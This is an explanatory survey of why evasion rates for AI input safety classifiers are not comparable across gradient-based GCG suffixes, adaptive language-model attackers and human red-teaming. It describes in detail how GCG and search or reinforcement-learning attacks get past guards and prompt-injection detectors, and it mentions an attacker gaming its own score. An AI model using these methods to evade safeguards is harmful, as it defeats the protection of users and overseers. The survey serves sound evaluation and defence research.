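# Evasion rates of input safety classifiers under gradient-based suffixes, adaptive language-model attackers and human red-teamers: why the numbers are not comparable

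## Input safety classifiers and what an evasion rate counts

An input safety classifier, or guard, is a model that scores the text sent to an AI system and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Developers put guards in front of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request. People who want a forbidden answer rework their requests until one gets through, and researchers imitate them to test guards. Researchers usually report an evasion rate, which is the share of harmful inputs that the guard lets through under a stated attack.

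Researchers measure evasion rates in three ways. Some compute a string of text that pushes a model towards the wrong verdict, some have a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and some recruit people to try to evade the classifier. Each method produces a number that looks like a measure of the classifier's strength, and readers tend to compare these numbers directly.

### What a guard receives and returns

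Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, labels a string of text "benign" or "malicious". The label depends on a score between 0 and 1, so somebody has to choose the cut-off. The model can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

Other guards are themselves language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier built at the AI company Anthropic. The whole input is placed in a template that describes the task, and a language model is trained to produce the verdict as its next token. Some guards have more than two possible verdicts. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reproduces one vendor's recipe, in which a fixed list of questions yields probabilities that determine one of four actions: pass, review, block, or referral to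 a support path. Review starts at 0.35 and blocking at 0.70. A message sent to review has been neither passed nor blocked, so one researcher could reasonably count it as an evasion and another could reasonably count it as caught.

An input classifier is rarely the only safeguard. An output classifier can also check the reply, and the one that Sharma and colleagues describe does so while the model is still writing. At each token, it estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and it cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. They compare the combined safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

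Some attacks leave the prompt and the reply each looking harmless on its own. To catch them, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the reply, together with the prompt, as it grows. To reduce compute, it also split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, and one that it flags is blocked only if the second stage also flags it, so an attacker can get through by fooling either stage.

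How much a missed harmful prompt matters depends on which defenses still apply after the classifier. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes an early design in which a classifier decided which prompts would get extra protective instructions. The classifier judged 116 of the 300 harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set, to be safe. Those 116 prompts (39%) accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The developers removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request, including harmless ones.

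### Two jobs: jailbreaks and prompt injections

A guard may have to catch jailbreaks, which are harmful requests from the user, or prompt injections, which are instructions that somebody else has planted in a web page, email or document that the system reads for the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes much of the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so that text meant as data can act as a command. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, while injections target particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

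User prompts and retrieved documents call for different levels of strictness. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page, which documents Meta's original guard from 2024, explains that developers want to give users latitude and stop only explicit violations. A retrieved document should not contain anything that looks like a prompt, so a stricter filter makes sense there. The 2024 guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Its successor labels both "malicious", which is simpler to use but makes a single evasion rate depend on the mix of the two in the test set.

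Even guards that screen user requests are built to detect different things. Llama Guard, an older Meta model, classifies text by category of harm, while Prompt Guard detects attempts to override a system's safety features. A harmful question in plain words is therefore a clear miss if Llama Guard passes it, but arguably not something Prompt Guard is meant to catch. A benchmark that runs both guards on the same prompts will still record a miss for each guard that passes the question.

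### Three events behind one percentage

For an attacker who wants harmful help, getting past the guard is only the start. The model behind it may still refuse, and if it does answer, the answer may be worthless. Three events have to occur together, and the probability that they do is

P(success) = P(miss) × P(comply given miss) × P(useful given both).

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 harmful requests. The guard misses 20% of them, which leaves 200. The model answers 30% of those, or 60, and half of the answers are of real use, or 30. Overall success is 3%. The researcher could headline 20%, 6% or 3%, and each figure would be a correct description of the same experiment. (For a prompt injection the second event is that the model follows the planted instruction, and the third is that the resulting action achieves what the attacker wanted.)

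The formula holds even if the events are not independent, but each factor must be measured on the inputs that passed the previous step. The 30% is a compliance rate among requests that got past this guard, which are not a typical sample. A heavily disguised request may get past the guard because it is hard to understand, and the model may have trouble understanding it too. Multiplying a miss rate from one paper by a compliance rate from another is therefore not valid.

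*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guards, reports both the share of attacks that pass the guard and the share that pass it and also draw a harmful reply. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates themselves are out of date, but the gap between them is still useful. With Llama Guard as an input filter in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 70.4% of attack prompts passed the filter, averaged over nine attacks, and 22.7% succeeded in drawing a harmful reply. With no guard, 23.7% succeeded. The filter stopped nearly three in ten prompts but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, presumably because the model would have refused most of the stopped prompts anyway.

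The evasion rate and the success rate can differ even more for individual attacks. The same filter passed 95.2% of a fixed set of translated prompts and 100% of the prompts from X-Teaming, an attack in which several cooperating models plan and revise a conversation. Despite these similar evasion rates, the attacks' success rates were 4.4% and 91%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and counted only replies with its top score for harm and detail, which folds compliance and usefulness into one verdict. Pulling those two apart is awkward, since checking whether instructions for a weapon would work takes an expert and is not something to publish. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round this. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers, made models refuse them, applied jailbreaks, and marked the answers.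 That gave them one rate for replies that were not refusals and another for correct answers among those replies. The "tax" is the relative loss of accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

On models from 2024, some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy, while others that succeeded just as reliably reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

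That loss is smaller in newer models, so defenders can rely on it less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five scientific benchmarks. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost 7.7%. In the example above, raising the useful share from 50% to 90% increases overall success from 3% to 5.4% with the same guard. The experiment also supports the warning about multiplying, because some of the more elaborate disguises evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's capability by about a third.

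Zhu and colleagues report an evasion rate that is the share of jailbroken queries their classifier does not block. The classifier scores the whole exchange, so this rate can depend on the model's reply, unlike the evasion rate of an input classifier.

The miss is the easiest of the three events to count. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on machine learning once had clear goals, such as getting spam past a filter. With free-form text, whether a reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. An input guard is still a classifier of the older sort, so its misses are easy to count once someone has decided which inputs are harmful. Most of the difficulty comes from the second and third events, where the choice of judge can change the rate considerably.

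### What the attacker can see, and what the attack was built against

An evasion rate also depends on the threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, access, knowledge, feedback and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can send inputs and see the model's confidence. At the most restricted level, the attacker sees only the final reply or verdict. NIST adds a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

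Seeing the classifier's scores gives an attacker a large practical advantage. If a rewritten request is still blocked but its score has dropped from 0.98 to 0.81, the attacker can tell that the rewrite helped, which a refusal alone would not show.

A guarded system contains at least two models, and an attacker's access can differ between them. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and study its weights, even if the language model behind it is available only through a company's website. Attackers can also learn from public documentation, such as the vendor recipe in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, which contains the questions that the guard will apply. Two attacks can both be called "black-box" even though the attacker gets different feedback. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports a repeat of its main attack in which the attacker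 no longer received the model's replies and learned only that each attempt had failed.

Attacks also differ in whether they were prepared for the defence under test. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs collected without reference to that defence. A transferred attack was optimised against a different model, often a stand-in that the attacker can inspect, in the hope that it will work on the target too. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that most tests of language-model defences reuse old prompt sets or run generic attacks unchanged, and NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones.

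The term "adaptive" is only clear if a report says what the attack adapts to. The *SoK* benchmark tuned its gradient-based suffixes to the language model and then tested them on each guard, so they were direct attacks on the model but transferred attacks on the guards. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a new guard, distinguishes two other cases: attacks that respond to feedback from the model and the guard together, and a search for suffixes that aims only to make the guard answer "allow". Access to the weights does not determine whether an attack is adaptive. A person who sees only refusals can still adapt to them, and a laboratory that has all the weights may still run an old list of attacks.

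### Three families of attack

In a gradient-based suffix attack, the attacker picks a target output, such as a "benign" verdict from the classifier or a compliant opening from the model, and searches for a string of tokens that makes that output more likely when appended to the request. The best-known method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. It needs white-box access to either the target model or a stand-in, and its effort is naturally measured in gradient steps and computing time. The strings tend to be gibberish, so a filter for improbable text may catch them while passing ordinary sentences.

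In the second family, the attacker is a language model. It proposes a version of the request, receives the reply or a score, and rewrites the request, often with another model judging each attempt. Some versions develop several rewrites in parallel and drop the weak ones, while others update the attacker's weights with reinforcement learning. The attacker can work from replies alone, although scores help. Researchers usually state the budget in queries, which doesn't account for the attacker's quality, so a hundred queries from a weak model count the same as a hundred from a strong one.

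In human red-teaming, people try to break the system, either as invited experts or as participants in a bug bounty, where a company pays for each serious flaw. They mostly work with black-box access, and the resources they require are working hours and prize money. The goal is often a universal jailbreak, one strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a domain. Percentages are a poor measure of this work, since a person who fails 999 times and then finds such a strategy has broken the system. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries submitted, a unit with no direct counterpart in a table of evasion rates.

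Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the medical example of comparing one group's survival rate after three years with another's after two. Adding more patients would not make the comparison sound, because the two rates estimate different things. The quantity a rate is meant to estimate is called its estimand. Their conditions for a meaningful comparison are that it makes sense to compare the estimands and that each observed rate validly measures its own estimand. A 20% miss rate on a fixed list of prompts and a 20% success rate for an attacker with a thousand tries per prompt fail the first condition, even if each team counted carefully.

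## Experiments with gradient-based suffixes

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as a way to make a chat model answer requests it would normally refuse, not as a way to get past a guard. Researchers who test guards have since used the method in at least four different ways, and most of them call the result "GCG". Because of these differences, the same guard can catch every GCG prompt in one experiment and one in fifty in another.

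### How GCG searches for a suffix

The attacker starts with a harmful request *q*, a suffix *x* made of filler tokens, and a target *y*, usually the first few words of a reply that complies. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of its input, so the attacker can compute how likely the target is and turn that into a loss:

L(x) = −log p(y | q, x).

A target with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a loss of 9.2, and one with a probability of one half gives 0.7. GCG tries to lower the loss by changing one suffix token at a time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which turns the method against a jailbreak detector, breaks each step into four parts:

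1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. For this purpose a token is a long list of numbers, one for each entry in the model's vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. The gradient therefore contains an estimate, for every possible replacement, of how the loss would change.
2. At each position, keep the *k* replacements that look most promising.
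3. Draw a random batch of *B* swaps from this pool, run the model on each one, and record the actual loss.
4. Make the swap that gave the lowest loss, and start again.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can make about 640,000 single-token swaps in a 20-token suffix. If *k* is 256, the gradient narrows these to 5,120, and with a batch size of 512 the attacker then tests a tenth of them on the model.

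The third part is necessary because the gradient is only a rough guide. It estimates the effect of a very small change to the input. That works for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for a different token, and for a change that large the estimate can be badly off or even have the wrong sign. The search is also greedy. It takes the best single swap available, so it can miss a pair of swaps that would help only together. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

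Against a chat model, the loss only approximates the attacker's goal, because the model may produce the compliant opening and then refuse anyway. A guard is easier to attack in this respect. The attacker can optimize directly for the "safe" verdict, and the evasion succeeds once the guard gives that verdict.

### What a suffix costs

In the original 2023 setting, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step. One 20-token suffix therefore costs

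500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations,

plus 500 gradient computations. An attacker who wants a separate suffix for each of 100 requests needs 25.6 million evaluations. The method worked well on the models of the time: *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) gives its original success rates as 100% on Vicuna-7B and 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models that are now history.

The attacker runs each evaluation in the search on a private copy of the model, not through a company's service. The company therefore sees only the finished prompt and has no chance to slow the search or close the account. Computing time does limit the attacker, but Nasr and colleagues do not think defenders should count on that. They distinguish real computational hardness, as in cryptography, from a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs could overcome in a day.

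### Which model the attacker optimises against

The attacker can run GCG against the guard, against the chat model, against both, or against some other model altogether.

| The attacker optimises the suffix against | Weights the attacker needs | What the guard's miss rate then measures |
|---|---|---|
| The chat model only | The chat model's | How the guard copes with a strange string that nobody aimed at it |
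| The guard only | The guard's | How easily the attacker can change the guard's verdict |
| The chat model and the guard | Both | How easily one prompt can satisfy both objectives |
| A different chat model | The stand-in's | How the guard copes with a string made for some other model |

To attack both models, the attacker adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = L_chat(x) + λ × L_guard(x),

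where λ sets how much weight the guard receives. The rest of the search stays the same. *Revisiting JBShield* extends GCG in this way, with a budget of 600 steps.

Many experiments optimise the suffix against the chat model alone, which may hardly be an attack on the guard. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several guards flag plain harmful requests and GCG prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged 93.1% of the plain requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and 91.7% of the GCG prompts. WildGuard flagged 99.8% and 99.7%, so the suffix made almost no difference for either guard. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 48.1% of the plain requests and 61.3% of the GCG prompts, so the odd-looking suffix seems to have made the prompts easier to detect.

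A high detection rate under ordinary GCG may mean only that the guard reacts to gibberish, not that it recognises harm. In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a filter for improbable text. It let through 3% of the GCG prompts in their GPT-3.5 test and every prompt from nine other attacks.

If the chat model's weights are secret, researchers often transfer a suffix from an open model. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) still does this with Vicuna, using 500 steps and batches of 512, and labels the result GCG. Wang, Wu and colleagues used the same stand-in model and budget. With their suffixes, GPT-3.5 replied without refusing to 56% of the requests, but GPT-4 did so for only 8%. GPT-4 may have resisted this type of attack well, or suffixes made for Vicuna may have suited it poorly. An attacker with GPT-4's weights might have done much better.

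### The same search, aimed at the guard

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between attacking the chat model alone and attacking both the chat model and its guard. Their paper was mainly meant to present a new guard, LADE, which uses the chat model's own token probabilities instead of a separate classifier model. It takes the probabilities that the chat model assigns to the first token of its reply, before the model writes anything. Some tokens, only a few of them words of refusal, become more or less likely when a request is harmful. LADE compares the probabilities of 500 such tokens with those for known harmful requests, and blocks the request if the average distance to the five nearest is small enough.

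Lee and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each guard and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. Ordinary GCG searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the chat model begin a harmful reply. The adaptive version also tried to lower the guard's harmfulness score or, for LADE, to push the distance above the threshold. The attacks used 50 harmful prompts and ran for 200 steps with 128 candidates per step, or 25,600 candidates per prompt, a tenth of the original GCG setting.

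| Guard | Detection rate, suffix aimed at the chat model | Detection rate, suffix aimed at both | Evasion rate, suffix aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.613 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.917 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.020 | 98% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.997 | 0.220 | 78% |
| LADE | 1.000 | 0.480 | 52% |

According to the study, the algorithm and budget stayed the same and only the objective changed. With that change, Llama Guard 3 went from catching every prompt to catching one in 50. An attacker could run this search on one workstation GPU, even with the added compute for the chat model and the gradients. On one such GPU, Lee and colleagues measured 86 milliseconds per input for Llama Guard 4, so checking 25,600 candidates one after another would take about 37 minutes, and processing them in batches would be faster.

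The table's ordinary-GCG rates for these guards probably come from a larger and different set of prompts than the rates in the other column. With 50 prompts, every rate would be a multiple of 0.02, but 0.917, 0.997 and 0.613 are not. They do fit 300 prompts, which would be 50 for each of the six chat models in the study's main experiments. If so, the two columns are not perfectly matched, though this hardly affects a fall from 92% to zero.

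The sample is also small for ranking the guards. LADE caught 24 of the 50 adaptive prompts (95% confidence interval about 35% to 61%) and WildGuard caught 11 (about 13% to 35%). LADE's lead is probably real, but it could be modest or very large. Another reason for caution is that LADE's developers ran the test and had to design an attack on their own defence, and the result doesn't show how much harder an outsider would have tried.

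A follow-up in the same study shows that LADE's detection rate can fall below 48%. Lee and colleagues gave LADE a second set of reference examples, made from AutoDAN prompts that had got past it. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves readable prompts instead of gibberish. The new examples raised detection of other AutoDAN prompts from 42% to 93.5%, and the false-alarm rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. Lee and colleagues then optimised new GCG suffixes against the extended version, which caught 48% of the new prompts. The original LADE caught 24% of them, half of its score in the first round.

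Lee and colleagues think LADE did better than the other guards because it reads its signal from the chat model itself. The attacker therefore has to disguise the model's first reaction to the request and still get a harmful reply out of it. A separate guard reacts to different things than the chat model does, so the attacker can work fairly independently on evading the guard and getting a harmful reply. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out the possibility that LADE's distance score gives the search a poor gradient to follow. If so, a search without gradients might do much better.

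The table counts the prompts a guard missed, whether or not the chat model complied with them. In the study's main tests, 50 ordinary GCG prompts drew no harmful replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct even without a guard, so a guard that caught all of them prevented no harm. Lee and colleagues give no compliance rate for the adaptive attack, so the 52% evasion rate against LADE is an upper limit on the attack's success rate.

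### When the guard is fooled but the attack fails

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the guard's performance and the attack's final success in *RedVisor*, and the two changed by very different amounts. RedVisor is a defence against prompt injection in which a small add-on to the chat model first writes an analysis of the incoming document, quoting any sentences that look like planted instructions. The model then switches the add-on off and answers the user with this analysis in its context.

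The researchers used GCG to find suffixes that made RedVisor report no injection. On Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the text RedVisor flagged and the planted text fell from 0.94 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The attack success rate rose only from 3% to 5%. It rose from 4% to 7% on Mistral-7B and from 3% to 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B. An attack counted as successful if the model printed a string that the planted instruction had asked for.

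Liu and colleagues suggest that a suffix which hides the injection from the detector also garbles it, so that the chat model no longer follows it. But the attack was also incomplete, because its objective rewarded only getting past the detector and included nothing to keep the injected instruction working. The attacker they assume has all the weights and could optimise for both goals at once, as in the LADE experiment. They do not report that test, or how many steps or candidates they used in the one they ran.

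The 3% and 5% figures differ in the type of attack as well as in its target, because the 3% is an average over five simple rule-based attacks. The rise of two percentage points amounts to only about four of the 208 test documents. The overlap score falls both when RedVisor misses an injection completely and when it quotes only part of one, so it is not an evasion rate.

RedVisor's results also include an unequal comparison under a single heading. When the researchers aimed GCG at the chat model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 51% with the StruQ defence, 44% with SecAlign, and never with RedVisor. StruQ and SecAlign work by retraining the chat model and have no separate detector. The researchers do not state explicitly whether they optimised the suffixes on the retrained models, but if they did, they were attacking those two defences directly. The same procedure did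 not target RedVisor's detector. The 5% success rate from the attack on the detector is a fairer comparison with 51% and 44%, and it is still far lower.

### When a weak attack makes a guard look strong

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report three of the four kinds of GCG experiment for the same guards, which few studies do, although those guards are now out of date. Their SelfDefend system runs a second language model alongside the chat model to check each request. They fine-tuned two versions of this guard on verdicts from GPT-4. One identifies the harmful part of a prompt, and the other first summarises what the user seems to want.

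When GCG targeted the guard alone, the original Llama Guard missed 100% of the prompts, while the two fine-tuned guards missed 8% and 9%. On these figures, the fine-tuned guards look more than ten times as robust as the original.

Two other results from the same paper make that conclusion doubtful. Wang, Wu and colleagues also showed the guards suffixes that they had optimised against Vicuna, without any reference to the guards. In the GPT-3.5 test, both fine-tuned guards missed 8% of these. Aiming GCG directly at the guards therefore gained the attacker next to nothing, which is a sign that the search was not working. (Against Llama Guard it clearly did work, raising the miss rate from about 40% to 100%.)

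In the remaining experiment, each prompt contained two optimised strings, one for the guard and one for the chat model. With the guard that picks out harmful text, 32% of these attacks succeeded against the whole system. An attack can succeed only if the guard misses it, so this guard must have missed at least 32% of the prompts, four times the 8% it missed in the experiment meant to test it alone. The 8% figure therefore understates how vulnerable the guard was to an attacker with its weights.

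The guard that summarises the user's intent held up better, with 4% of the combined attacks succeeding. This may be partly because the researchers gave GCG a much less probable target. It had to make this guard output a whole sentence that described the harmful request and then cleared it, whereas the other guard only had to output a single word. A different target might have given a different result, so this guard's low rate is also specific to the attack.

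### Variation between runs and newer versions of GCG

Two GCG runs with identical settings can produce suffixes of very different strength. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for a small chat model, Gemma2-2B-it, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Adding a term to the objective made suffixes work on up to five times as many requests in some cases, without extra computation.

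These were attacks on chat models, but there is no obvious reason why attacks on guards should vary less. Real attackers can run the search several times and keep the best suffix. The LADE, RedVisor and SelfDefend experiments report one rate per guard and no spread over repeated runs, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain by repeating the search.

Researchers are also still improving the search. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that the position of the optimised tokens within the prompt substantially affects success rates, so a test limited to suffixes can miss weaknesses. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps GCG's basic step but runs many short searches and continues only selected ones. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tries to reduce the computation needed by replacing token swaps with continuous optimisation. Attackers are no longer limited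 to GCG with its 2023 default settings, so withstanding that attack doesn't show that a guard would withstand newer ones.

### Guards whose weights are secret

The attacks that brought detection close to zero all used the guard's own weights. This is realistic for Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and WildGuard, whose weights are public. Suppose that a company puts an unmodified Llama Guard 4 in front of a chat model whose weights are secret. An attacker can optimise against a local copy of the guard for as long as they like, but has no gradients for the chat model and must get it to comply by other means. Optimising against both models, as in the LADE experiment, assumes more access than this attacker has. Optimising against the guard alone matches the attacker's situation more closely, provided that the researcher also checks whether the prompts still work on the chat model.

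If the company trains its own guard and keeps the weights secret, an attacker cannot run GCG against it directly. The attacker's best use of gradients would be to optimise a suffix against an open guard and try it on the secret one. None of the three guard studies tested this. Their transferred suffixes came from attacks on chat models, which are optimised to make the model answer rather than to change a guard's verdict.

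Even between chat models, the evidence on transfer is mixed. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 paper, found that GCG suffixes are inherently universal and transferable, even when the attacker optimises on one model and one request. In the SelfDefend results, attacks from the same stand-in model succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 8% on GPT-4, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on the target. The 100% evasion rate against Llama Guard 4 is therefore good evidence that an attacker with the weights can defeat that guard, but very little evidence about the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic do not release. A simple first test of transfer between classifiers would be to count how many of the suffixes that defeated Llama Guard 4 also evade WildGuard.

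## Experiments with language models as adaptive attackers

An attacker without access to a classifier's weights can still send it text, see what it blocks and try again. Researchers now use language models to do this. The model bases each new attempt on earlier failures, so its success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the researchers allow and what feedback it receives after each one.

### The loop behind the attacks

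Nasr and colleagues describe these attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes several versions of the malicious text, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and uses the results to update how it generates the next batch. GCG follows the same loop but changes one token at a time, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole text at once and use the target's reply to work out why an attempt failed.

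Evolutionary search updates a store of past attempts at each step. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker. At each step, their program gave it a selection of earlier attempts, with their scores and the replies they received, and asked for eight new versions. The program then tried these on the guarded system and kept the best attempts of several kinds, so that the search would not settle too early on variants of one idea. At eight versions per step, their limit of 800 queries allows about 100 steps. They also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and doubt that the choice between the two matters much.

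Reinforcement learning also changes the attacker's weights. In each session, the attacker sends a candidate, receives the reply and a score, reflects on both and sends a revision, for five rounds. The best of the five scores is the session's result. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions per sample, or 160 attempts, and trained the attacker to produce more attempts like those that scored well. Reinforcement learning requires an attacker model whose weights the researcher can change, while search works with any model that accepts queries.

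Both methods need a score that reflects partial progress, because a search guided only by success or failure is little better than random guessing. In the search attack, a second language model read the target's output and rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The reinforcement-learning attacks relied largely on the target model's probabilities, so an attempt scored well if it made the desired output more likely. An attacker who sees only finished replies could not compute that score.

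An attacker can also raise its score without getting closer to its goal. In one of the reinforcement-learning experiments, the attacker learned that the target would echo highly repetitive text, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

Information about how the defence works also helps the attacker. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper that proposed each defence. The search attack was tested with and without such information on MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and flags a possible planted instruction if the agent takes the same action both times. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with knowledge of its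 design and implementation.

The search attacker's 800 queries and the 256,000 private evaluations of a standard GCG run measure different things. The search attacker sends every query to the real target, where the operator could notice them. It also makes calls to Gemini at its maximum thinking budget and to the critic, which the query count doesn't include.

### Search against four detectors

Nasr and colleagues released their study of 12 defences in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most. Four of the 12 are stand-alone detectors, which are guards in the sense used here. Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI are small classifiers, and the fourth is Google's Model Armor, whose design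 is secret. The researchers chose suitable attacks for each defence instead of running all of them. On these four they used search and, separately, a contest for human attackers, but not reinforcement learning.

The search experiments used 80 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks while some of the data it reads contains a planted instruction. An attack counted as successful on a sample if at least one version made the agent carry out the planted task within 800 queries. The attacker saw the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The static attack in the table is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. All the results are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

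| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard had a perfect result against the static attack, but it failed to protect 71% of the samples when the attacker used search against the same agent. The detectors slowed the attacker down, but the median successful search still needed fewer than 50 queries. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the limit.

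These success rates are for the whole guarded system, so each detector's evasion rate under the same attack must be at least as high. They also depend on the model behind the detector. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Gemini, search succeeded on 56% of samples against Model Armor and 75% against PromptGuard.

The medians leave out every sample on which the search failed, which makes the attacker look more efficient when failures are common. With PIGuard, the search succeeded on about 57 of the 80 samples, so the median is the 29th-fastest success. A median over all 80 samples would fall between the 40th and the 41st and would be higher than 46. A detector evaded on only one of 80 samples, after five queries, would have a median of five and would look weaker than PIGuard.

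Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use their figures to compare defences, and this applies even to the four detectors they tested on the same benchmark. With 80 samples, a rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 95%, so the study cannot distinguish between Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. For Protect AI, they also excluded some planted tasks that the detector made impossible, so its rate covers a different set of samples. They ran each search once, although they report that results vary greatly between runs.

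The detectors also block different amounts of harmless work. An agent protected by PIGuard completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a detector, so some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much. Overblocking cannot be the whole explanation, because Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks. The researchers say it is unclear whether any of the resistance would remain if developers tuned the detectors to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

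Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against one other kind of detector, Data Sentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats this as a sign that the text contains instructions. The attacker had to pass this check and make the main model do a task other than the user's. It did both in every case, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker made no progress until around the middle of training, when it found a few attempts that partly worked, and then it improved very quickly. A researcher with a smaller budget might have stopped before that point and reported that the defence had held. The score in this experiment included how likely the detector was to output the secret key, which an outside attacker would not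 normally be able to see.

### How much further rounds add

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect of extra rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their benchmark has no input classifier. The defenders are language models in roles such as sorting support tickets or reviewing expense claims, and a program checks whether the attacker has made them produce a forbidden output. Three models took turns as attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, with five battles for each combination of attacker, defender and scenario, or 945 in total. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first success. The attacker remembered all earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

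| Rounds counted | Success against Claude Opus 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

These rates all come from the same battles, measured after different numbers of rounds. A test that counted only the first round would have found almost no successful attacks on the three models. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended, so 11.4% is not an upper limit. Opus looks slightly weaker than GPT-5.4 after 10 rounds and slightly stronger after 15, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

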